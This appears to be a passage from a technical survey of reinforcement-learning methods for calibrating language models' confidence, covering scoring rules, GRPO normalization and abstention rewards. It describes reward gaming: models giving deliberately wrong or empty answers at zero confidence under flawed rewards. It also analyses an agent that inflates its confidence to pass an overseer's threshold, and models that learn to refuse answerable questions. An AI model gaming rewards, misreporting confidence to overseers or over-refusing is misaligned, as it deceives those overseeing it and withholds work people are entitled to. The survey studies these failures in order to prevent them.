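QAMPARI is a harder test. Each question has many correct answers, and the model states its confidence in each answer it lists. Training on QAMPARI reduced the ECE from 0.53 to 0.08 and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69. Only about a quarter of the listed answers were correct, both before and after training. A model trained only on single-answer questions reached an ECE of 0.18 on QAMPARI, so part of the improvement in calibration carried over.

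Results on other subjects were mixed. The models in this table learned from TriviaQA and then answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and from medical exams (MedQA):

| Method | MedQA: ECE | AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Probe | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Log-score reward | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

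The trained model's confidence became more informative on both tests, but its calibration improved only on MedQA. Its AUROC of about 0.65 was also far below the 0.86 it reached on trivia.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

Keeping the answer fixed means that training can't make it more accurate. Damani and colleagues wanted a single reward to improve both. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the ordinary checked reward. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

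$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A correct answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at full confidence earns −1. At zero confidence, any answer earns 0. The worry is that the two terms might conflict, so that a model could gain on calibration by giving worse answers. The expected reward rules this out:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, because that makes the second term zero. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, less than the $p^2$ expected from any answer with some chance of being right.

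The correctness term needs at least the weight it has here. With half that weight, the expected reward at $q = p$ would be $p^2 - p/2$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model would then get a higher expected reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Without a correctness term, a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns the same reward as a correct answer given with full confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model already trained for accuracy and rewarding it only with the Brier score. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

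### Where the log score fails

Combining a correctness reward with the log score does not give the same guarantee. At $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being correct | RLCR (Brier score) | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

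Under the log score, an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being correct earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, because the penalty for uncertainty outweighs the reward for being right. Raising the weight on correctness to 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%. No finite weight entirely removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the log penalty has no limit, but a weight of about 7 would be enough if the program limits confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999.

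*Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem because the answer, and therefore $p$, is already fixed when the model states its confidence. The update never reinforces a deliberately wrong answer for scoring well, so the model can increase its reward only by moving $q$ towards $p$. Training the confidence tokens could still change the answers indirectly, since the same weights produce both, but accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its pre-training-run level for all five models.

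Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a small guessing game. The prompt gave the model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. It also allowed the model to answer −1 with zero confidence, though −1 was never correct. The model trained with the log score gave that answer almost every time and was never right, while the model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

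The same log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for RLCR. One likely reason there was no collapse is that the game's prompt described the winning strategy, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to find it by chance while sampling. A model that explored more might find it, so the HotpotQA result is only weak evidence that the log reward is safe.

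### RLCR on HotpotQA

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. A program marked the answer by exact match. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

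The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct. Each test question came with both relevant paragraphs. The last three columns are averages over six datasets on other subjects.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
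| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Brier reward on analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence for every answer. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

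The method in the fourth row, like *Rewarding Doubt*, leaves the answer out of the update, but it reached a much lower AUROC than RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for accuracy may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got excellent results by training confidence alone, so the starting point seems the more likely explanation.

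Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The RLCR model's ECE rose only to 0.09 when it had to skip the analysis, and the correctness-trained model's ECE fell only to 0.34 when it had to write one.

RLCR performed less well on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it matched the classifier's ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with the classifier's 0.78. A version first trained to imitate uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 also reached 0.78, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, partly because it tended to put numbers in the answer field regardless of the question. Adding one line to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

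The benefit also varied by model. On HotpotQA, using RLCR instead of the correctness reward lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

The average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks hides two opposite errors, which appear when the datasets are in order of difficulty:

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
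|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time, so even stating 0% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.12. Its actual ECE of 0.34 therefore reflects mainly overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, even stating 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.09, so its actual ECE of 0.30 reflects mainly underconfidence. The untrained model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.00, so RLCR made calibration worse there.

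The confidence scores apparently moved too little as the difficulty changed. Training on questions that the model could answer less than half the time probably taught it a middling level of confidence, which suits TriviaQA but not tests that are much easier or harder. The scores did vary, though, since the AUROC was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. *Rewarding Doubt* may have had the same problem on CommonsenseQA, where its ECE was slightly higher than overconfidence alone could produce at its accuracy.

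Both experiments suggest that a scoring rule teaches a model how to tell stronger answers from weaker ones and how often its answers are right on the training questions. The first transfers better than the second. Training on questions of widely varying difficulty would be a natural remedy, and Damani and colleagues also recommend more diverse data.

### Five scoring rules for forecasts

Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability, but rules differ in how much they penalize a small error. If the true probability is $p$ and the model states $p + d$, the error adds $d^2$ to the expected loss under the Brier score and roughly $d^2/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$ under the log score. The log penalty is $2d^2$ at $p = 0.5$ and about $10.5d^2$ at $p = 0.05$, so the log score gives relatively more weight to accuracy on rare events. With limited training time, the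 choice of rule could therefore lead to different models.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about news events, such as whether an election candidate would win. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, read articles from before a cutoff date and stated the probability of the event. The reward depended on that probability and the actual outcome. The log score was safe to use because the model chose only a probability, not an answer, and so could not earn reward by answering wrong on purpose.

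They trained on 7,076 questions and tested on 965, changing only the scoring rule between runs. Besides the log and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score, which varies smoothly like the Brier score, and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. They left out the KL penalty because it would reward staying close to the original model even when that made the forecast worse. AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above those that didn't.

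| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so forecasting 28.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Training with each of the five rewards improved on the original model. Beta(8,8) did worst of the five, perhaps because it gives hardly any weight to the low probabilities that suit most of these events.

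The gaps among the other four are small, and the table comes from a single training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds. The log score had a slightly better mean Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the AUROCs were identical. The log score also had a lower mean ECE (0.043 against 0.066), but one of its three runs was no better than the Brier runs.

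The difference was clearer in a statistical breakdown of the errors. Training with the Brier score produced forecasts that contained more information about the outcomes, while training with the log score produced forecasts with less bias and less random noise. This difference held across the three seeds, but the study covers only one model and one dataset. For forecasting, using a proper scoring rule seems to matter much more than which of the common ones is used.

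### When another reward favours confidence

All these guarantees assume that nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence. The correctness term in RLCR satisfies this assumption because it depends only on the answer. A reward model trained on human preferences would violate it, since such models tend to score confident answers higher.

Suppose a developer adds the two together, and the reward model's preference amounts to a bonus of $b$ times the stated confidence. The expected reward is then

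$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p) + bq$$

Its derivative is $-2(q-p) + b$, so the best confidence to state is

$$q = p + \frac{b}{2}$$

With $b = 0.2$, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct should get a stated confidence of 70%, and any answer above 90% should get 100%. More training would bring the model closer to these inflated values. The inflation would hardly affect the AUROC, because it preserves the order of the scores except where they reach 100%. If the log score replaced the Brier score, the inflation would be approximately $b\,p(1-p)$, which is largest for answers with a 50% chance of being correct.

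A bonus for confidence can also come from the way people use the score. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that states its confidence before acting and needs approval from an overseer. If $g(q)$ is the chance of approval, $V$ is the value of the task to the agent, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and on acting independently, the agent's expected payoff is, apart from a constant,

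$$-w_C(q-p)^2 + w_A V g(q)$$

When the approval rule is smooth and the stake is small, the best report is approximately $p + \frac{w_A V}{2w_C}\,g'(p)$. If the rule is linear, this gives the earlier result, with $b = w_A V g'/w_C$.

If the overseer instead uses a strict threshold, approving everything at or above a confidence of $t$, the agent gains by exaggerating when $w_A V > w_C(t-p)^2$. With a threshold of 80% and a stake, $w_A V/w_C$, of 0.01, the agent states a confidence of exactly 80% on tasks with a true chance between 70% and 80%, and reports truthfully on the rest. An overseer who understands this can raise the threshold to 90%, so that only tasks with a true chance of at least 80% are approved. But if the stake is 0.09, the threshold would have to be 110%, and even a threshold of 100% would let through tasks with a 70% chance.

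The trilemma is that an agent can't always choose the most valuable action, state its true chance of success, and get approval. One case is enough to prove this. If the most valuable action has a 60% chance of success and approval requires at least 80%, a truthful report leads to rejection. The agent can accept rejection, exaggerate the chance, or choose a safer and less valuable action.

This assumes that the agent has a good estimate of its own chance of success that the overseer can't see, that some of its best actions fall below the threshold, and that calibration holds for each task, which is stricter than the usual definition. An agent that is right 85% of the time overall could state 85% for every task, pass every check with an ECE of zero, and always get approval. The overseer would learn nothing from its reports about which tasks are risky. The model that always stated 50% showed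 the same weakness of ECE, but here the agent has a reason to exploit it.

Detecting exaggerated confidence also takes many outcomes. By a bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 outcomes at the same stated confidence are enough to detect an inflation of 10 points with error rates of 5%, and about 15,000 are enough to detect an inflation of 2 points.

The theorem describes the best policy for a given payoff but doesn't prove that ordinary training will reach it. The accompanying experiment selected the best of several sampled answers instead of training a model with reinforcement learning. For a designer, the most useful part may be a proposed solution in which a separate critic states the confidence and earns reward only for calibration. *Rewarding Doubt* does something similar within one model by rewarding its confidence tokens based only on the score. That separation would disappear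 if a later round of preference training rewarded the whole response.

### Agreement with the model's own uncertainty

Scoring rules improve calibration, which is different from honesty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim instead for stated confidence that matches the model's internal uncertainty. They call this faithful calibration.

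RLMF estimates the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how consistently its other sampled answers agree. The model also writes a confidence score beside each sentence, and the sentence counts as faithful if that score is close to the estimate. The main reward is for faithfulness. Further terms reward correctness, ordinary calibration and format, so training still needs an answer key.

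The model also rates its own performance by predicting what share of an answer's confidence scores are faithful. If the prediction is $\hat F$ and the measured share is $F$, the accuracy of the self-rating is $Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$. In an otherwise ordinary GRPO update, without division by the standard deviation, this number changes the advantage of answers whose faithfulness reward $f$ is above the group's average:

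$$A = (o - \bar o) + (f - \bar f)(1 + Z)$$

Here $o$ is the sum of the other rewards. Answers with below-average faithfulness keep the unmodified $f - \bar f$. Among the more faithful answers, those that the model judged accurately are reinforced more strongly.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, including some on mathematics and science. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

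| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| with the same rewards but no self-rating | 0.77 | 40% |
| with RLMF | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| with the same rewards but no self-rating | 0.51 | 59% |
| with RLMF | 0.83 | 57% |

In a second stage, another language model replaced the numbers with phrases that express doubt. The resulting texts scored 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to hedge faithfully, scored 0.61 and 0.70 on the same measure, although both answered far more questions correctly.

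It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the self-rating. A prediction that is wrong by 0.3 still gives $Z = 0.91$, so the factor $1 + Z$ is usually close to 2. Compared with the version without self-rating, RLMF nearly doubles the reinforcement of every answer with above-average faithfulness, even if the model rated it inaccurately. A control with a constant factor of 2 would separate the effect of this stronger reinforcement from that of the self-rating.

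Faithfulness can also rise without the model becoming more truthful. If training makes a model give the same answer every time, a stated confidence of 100% is faithful even when the answer is wrong. The rewards for correctness and ordinary calibration discourage this, but the goals can still conflict. Including RLMF's self-rating worsened Llama's Brier score for internal confidence against correctness from 0.20 to 0.26, but improved Qwen's from 0.26 to 0.19.

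## How the policy-gradient algorithm affects calibration, 2025 to 2026

The self-rating in RLMF changed what the model learned, even though it altered the advantage and not the reward. Ordinary GRPO also alters the advantage when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that stating the true probability maximizes expected reward. Training can still move the model away from that probability if the algorithm rescales the reward in the wrong way before updating the model.

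### The same reward under four algorithms

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an event. They rewarded the models with the log score, based on the event's outcome rather than human preferences. They compared PPO, RLOO, GRPO, and a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The first task was synthetic, with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own hidden chance of "yes", drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A table stood in for the language model. For each category, it held the probability of giving each of 99 possible confidence reports, from 1% to 99%. Such a table can represent the right forecasts almost exactly, so any large miscalibration must come from the training algorithm.

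The second task used real data from experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes with CRISPR and measured how the cells responded. Qwen3-4B was given the name of a gene and 15 marker genes describing a cell trait, and it output the probability that reducing the first gene's activity would strongly affect that trait. Half the cases in the dataset were strong effects, and the test used genes left out of training.

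| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

ECE here compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. If every forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", all four algorithms had an accuracy of 75% on the synthetic task and 67% or 68% on the gene task, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the calibration problem.

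On the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every category with a true chance below one half. The true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the less likely outcome happens 25% of the time on average. Such forecasts should therefore have an ECE of about 0.24, which matches the measured value. AUROC fell because a category with a 55% chance received the same forecast as one with a 95% chance.

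PPO's clipping did not cause the miscalibration. Bereket and Leskovec also tried reusing each batch of samples for ten updates with clipping, and no algorithm's ECE changed by more than 0.003, even at a very tight clipping limit of 0.001.

The gene result may overstate how much GRPO harms calibration in practice. For the three well-calibrated models, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same step, although its validation reward had started falling early in training. Stopping GRPO sooner would probably have given a less overconfident model. The GRPO run included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to prevent the drift.

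### Why the division causes overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model samples two reports, 0.6 and 0.8. The Brier score provides the reward.

| | Report 0.6 | Report 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%): reward | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| minus the mean | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| divided by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%): reward | −0.36 | −0.64 |
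| minus the mean | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 |
| **Expected advantage without the division** | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected advantage with the division** | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The two reports are equally far from 0.7, so neither should be reinforced. Without the division, the expected advantage of the higher report is $0.7 \times 0.06 - 0.3 \times 0.14 = 0$, because the Brier score makes the rarer loss larger than the more common gain. The division makes them the same size, so the higher report, which gains more often, gets a positive expected advantage.

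The error can even reverse the direction of the update. If the two reports are 0.7 and 0.99, the expected advantage of 0.99 without the division is −0.04, which is correctly negative because 0.99 is the worse forecast. With the division it is +0.4 again, since 0.99 still scores higher whenever the event happens.

In larger groups, the division has a similar effect. Let $s_1$ be the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and $s_0$ when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO approximately divides the contribution to the update by $s_1$ when the event happens and by $s_0$ when it doesn't. This is equivalent to training on an event whose odds are $s_0/s_1$ times the true odds.

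How large is that factor? Under any smooth proper scoring rule, a small increase in the report $m$ changes the reward in proportion to $1-m$ if the event happens and to $m$ if it doesn't. When the sampled reports all lie close to $m$, the factor is therefore about $m/(1-m)$:

$$\text{target odds} \;\approx\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the true odds are 2.33. A model whose reports centre on 0.7 gets a target of about 0.84, and when its reports reach 0.84, the target moves to about 0.93. The target is higher than the current reports whenever $p$ is above one half and lower whenever $p$ is below it. This explains why the synthetic forecasts went to 99% and 1%.

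Bereket and Leskovec trained models only with the log score, but they also calculated the advantages GRPO would produce with the Brier score and found the same pattern. They suspected that other strictly proper rules would behave similarly, and the approximation above supports this.

### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. Their system trains GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They prove that with fixed evidence and a large group, the division replaces each outcome's true probability $p_k$ with

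$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k/(s_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(s_j+\epsilon)}$$

where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores if outcome $k$ happens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if every outcome has the same $s_k$.

Ye and colleagues point out that this distortion is not always overconfidence. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The model's forecasts all give each outcome a probability near one third, and they differ mainly in the probability of the first outcome. Under the Brier score, $s_k$ is then about twice as large for the first outcome as for the other two. Halving the first outcome's weight gives targets of 33%, 40% and 27%, so the most likely outcome ranks second.

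In their experiments, the distortion did take the form of overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made forecasts on new events progressively worse by both scores, though the model's top choice was right about as often. Most of the damage was to calibration, because the forecasts became too extreme. The proposition covers a single update with fixed evidence, so it doesn't rule out other effects in an agent that also chooses what to read.

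### When the sampled answers differ in correctness

A forecasting question's outcome determines the score of every forecast in the group, so GRPO divides the rewards by a standard deviation that depends on whether the event happens. On a trivia question, a group may contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO divides the rewards of both by the same standard deviation.

RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier score. Suppose a model samples four answers to one question, two right and two wrong, with one of each pair at 60% confidence and the other at 80%. The right answers earn 0.84 and 0.96, and the wrong ones earn −0.36 and −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.71 across all four. Raising confidence from 60% to 80% gains 0.12 on a right answer and loses 0.28 on a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the gain to 0.17 and the loss to 0.40. Their ratio stays the same,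 so the scoring rule still works within this group.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change how much each question counts, though. If nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the question gets more weight. Suppose a model can't tell apart two equally common kinds of question, and it answers one kind correctly 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time. It should state 70% for both. In large groups, the standard deviations are in the ratio 3 to 5, so the weighting raises the target to 75%.

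The full distortion returns if the model gives the same answer every time, because the answers in the group are then all right or all wrong. This may become more common as training makes a model's answers more consistent.

Damani and colleagues avoided these problems by not dividing by the group's standard deviation when they trained RLCR. Following earlier work on forecasting, they thought this might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. They also used no KL penalty, sampled 32 answers per question, and averaged the loss over all tokens in a local batch, a variant called BNPO. They didn't train a version with the division, so their results don't show how much leaving it out helped. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained *Rewarding Doubt* with PPO, which doesn't use the division either.

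### Correctness minus the stated probability

A model that chooses from a fixed list of options doesn't have to write a confidence score, because the probability it gives each option can serve as one. A very simple reward can then train calibration. The model samples an option $a$ from its probabilities $p_a$ and receives

$$r_a = c_a - p_a$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, multiplies this reward by $\nabla \log p_a$. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short derivation of the average update. The model samples option $a$ with probability $p_a$, and $\nabla \log p_a$ equals $\nabla p_a / p_a$, so the two probabilities cancel. Each option then contributes $(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a$, which is minus half the gradient of $(c_a - p_a)^2$. Adding up the options gives

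$$\text{average update} \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla B, \qquad B = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

Here $B$ is the Brier score over all the options, so on average the update reduces $B$ half as fast as gradient descent on $B$ would.

Suppose option A is correct on 70% of similar questions and option B on the other 30%. A model that gives A a probability of 70% and B 30% receives an average reward of $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$ for A and $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$ for B, so its probabilities don't change. If the reward were correctness alone, A would average 0.7 and B 0.3, and training would keep raising the probability of A until it reached 100%.

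The identity depends on treating $p_a$ in the reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The expected reward in this example is highest, at 0.02, when A has a probability of 60%, and it is 0 at 70%. The average reward is therefore a poor guide to whether training is improving calibration.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also break the identity. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, note that with two options, the divided advantages depend only on which answer earned more and how often the model sampled each. They left out the division because how far the stated probability is from the outcome would no longer matter.

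The experiment compares this reward with supervised training on *SanSi*, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that runs its layers eight times before choosing an option. The supervised version minimized the sum of the log and Brier losses for 1,000 steps. The other version trained the same way for the first 200 steps, then switched to reinforcement learning with 32 sampled answers per question. Both results are averages over three seeds on 10,027 test questions, some of which lacked the evidence needed for an answer.

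| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Firm answers despite missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.0% | 0.093 | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 0.076 | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning gave a lower ECE with every seed, but this may reflect the choice of scoring rule. The reinforcement learning version used only the Brier score after the first 200 steps, while the supervised version also minimized the log loss throughout. When Gan and colleagues trained with the log loss alone, the ECE rose to 0.104. A supervised run with only the Brier loss would show whether reinforcement learning itself helps.

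Antunes and colleagues used supervised scoring for their own model and did not test reinforcement learning. They argue that if the correct option is known, a program can compute the Brier score directly and avoid the noise from sampling. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when feedback covers only the chosen option. For example, an office that sends a letter to the wrong department may learn of the mistake without learning which department was right.

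### How training can make a model stop answering

Letting a model decline to answer can create another problem, even without the division. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected reward of $g = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$. As with Schulman's proposed rewards, the best policy answers only when $p$ is above a threshold, here $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 80% when $\lambda = 4$. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can instead produce a model that declines nearly everything, including questions it can answer.

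In their analysis, the model answers with probability $u = \sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number it computes from the question and $v_0$ is its value before training. The gradient with respect to $v$ is

$$u(1-u)\,\big[\,g - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward. The second comes from the KL penalty and pulls $v$ back towards its starting value. Both are multiplied by $u(1-u)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The distance $v - v_0$ keeps growing as this factor shrinks, but far too slowly to compensate.

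| Chance of answering | Push to answer from the reward | Pull back from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

These figures are for a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, with $\lambda = 4$, $\beta = 0.01$ and an original answer rate of 88%. Both forces favour answering, so this question alone would not cause a collapse. The collapse comes from other questions that use the same parameters. Suppose half the training questions are like this one, with $g = 0.75$, and the model gets the other half right only 20% of the time, with $g = -3$. Answering everything then loses 1.1 points per question on average. If early updates mainly change a general tendency to answer, that tendency falls for both kinds of question. By the time the hard questions stop lowering it, the easy ones exert almost no force to raise it.

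Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate $v$ for every question wouldn't collapse in this way. The collapse also happens only if answering every question loses reward on average and declining is a separate action.

The KL penalty is also too small to prevent the collapse. If a model that originally answered 88% of questions declines all of them, the penalty is only $0.01 \times \ln(1/0.12) \approx 0.02$, while in this example the model gains about 1 point per question. The average training reward therefore rises from about −1 towards 0, which looks like progress. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would make the penalty for total abstention infinite, but standard RLHF doesn't do this.

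GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation causes another error when answers become rare. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The threshold for answering therefore moves to 50%. With $\lambda = 4$, answering a question with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −1, but the update makes answering more likely. Discarding groups in which every reward is the same, a common way to save updates, doesn't prevent the collapse either, because it leaves the average effect per sampled answer unchanged.

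### Tests of the collapse and a repair

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with RLOO for the main test to rule out GRPO's division as the cause. The models answered trivia questions from a mix of easy and hard sets, chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. The first token of each response had to be one of two words, one meaning "answer" and the other "refuse".

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's median chance of answering 500 new easy questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates, with all three seeds. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run that kept the KL penalty but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. At the end of the collapsed run, the measured gradients from the reward and the KL penalty were both practically zero.

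A single run of a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten updates. It recovered after more than 6,000 updates, which is longer than most developers would wait. The median chance of answering the easy questions returned to 100%, but the mean reached only 65%.

The repair is to remove declining from training. The model always answers and gives a confidence $q$, and a program declines on its behalf after training if $q$ is below the threshold. In RLCR's notation, the reward is

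$$R = 2c + 1 - (q-c)^2$$

This is RLCR's reward with twice the weight on correctness, plus a constant. The extra weight matters when the model's probability of being right, $p$, is close to zero. Under RLCR, the expected reward of a calibrated answer is $p^2$, which is flat at $p = 0$, so a model that always fails and reports zero confidence initially has no incentive to improve. With the doubled weight, and leaving out the constant, the expected reward is $p + p^2$, which already increases at $p = 0$.

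Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward increased the share of questions it answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. Its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an answer rate of 98%, an accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05.

However, the confidence came from a small linear layer that read the model's internal state after the question, so the repair is untested on confidence that the model writes itself. The collapse is also untested with free-text refusals, where no single token decides whether to answer. *TruthRL* used a reward of this kind without runaway refusal, but it set $\lambda = 1$, where the division leaves the threshold at 50%, and answering everything may not have been a losing strategy on its training questions.

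## Rewards that make "I don't know" worth saying, 2024 to 2026

Training encourages a model to decline questions it can't answer only if declining earns more reward than a wrong answer. The earliest method covered here trained a reward model to learn this difference in reward from pairs of responses. Later methods set the difference as a number, which determines how certain the model should be before it answers.

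### Refusing questions outside the model's knowledge

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, kept the RLHF procedure but added automatic comparisons between answers and refusals. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), samples several answers to each question from the model it will train. If every answer is correct, a program ranks a correct answer above a refusal. If only some are correct, it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. If none is correct, it ranks a refusal above a wrong answer. For questions without an answer key, it ranks an answer above a refusal when more than half of the samples agree, and a refusal above an answer when fewer do.

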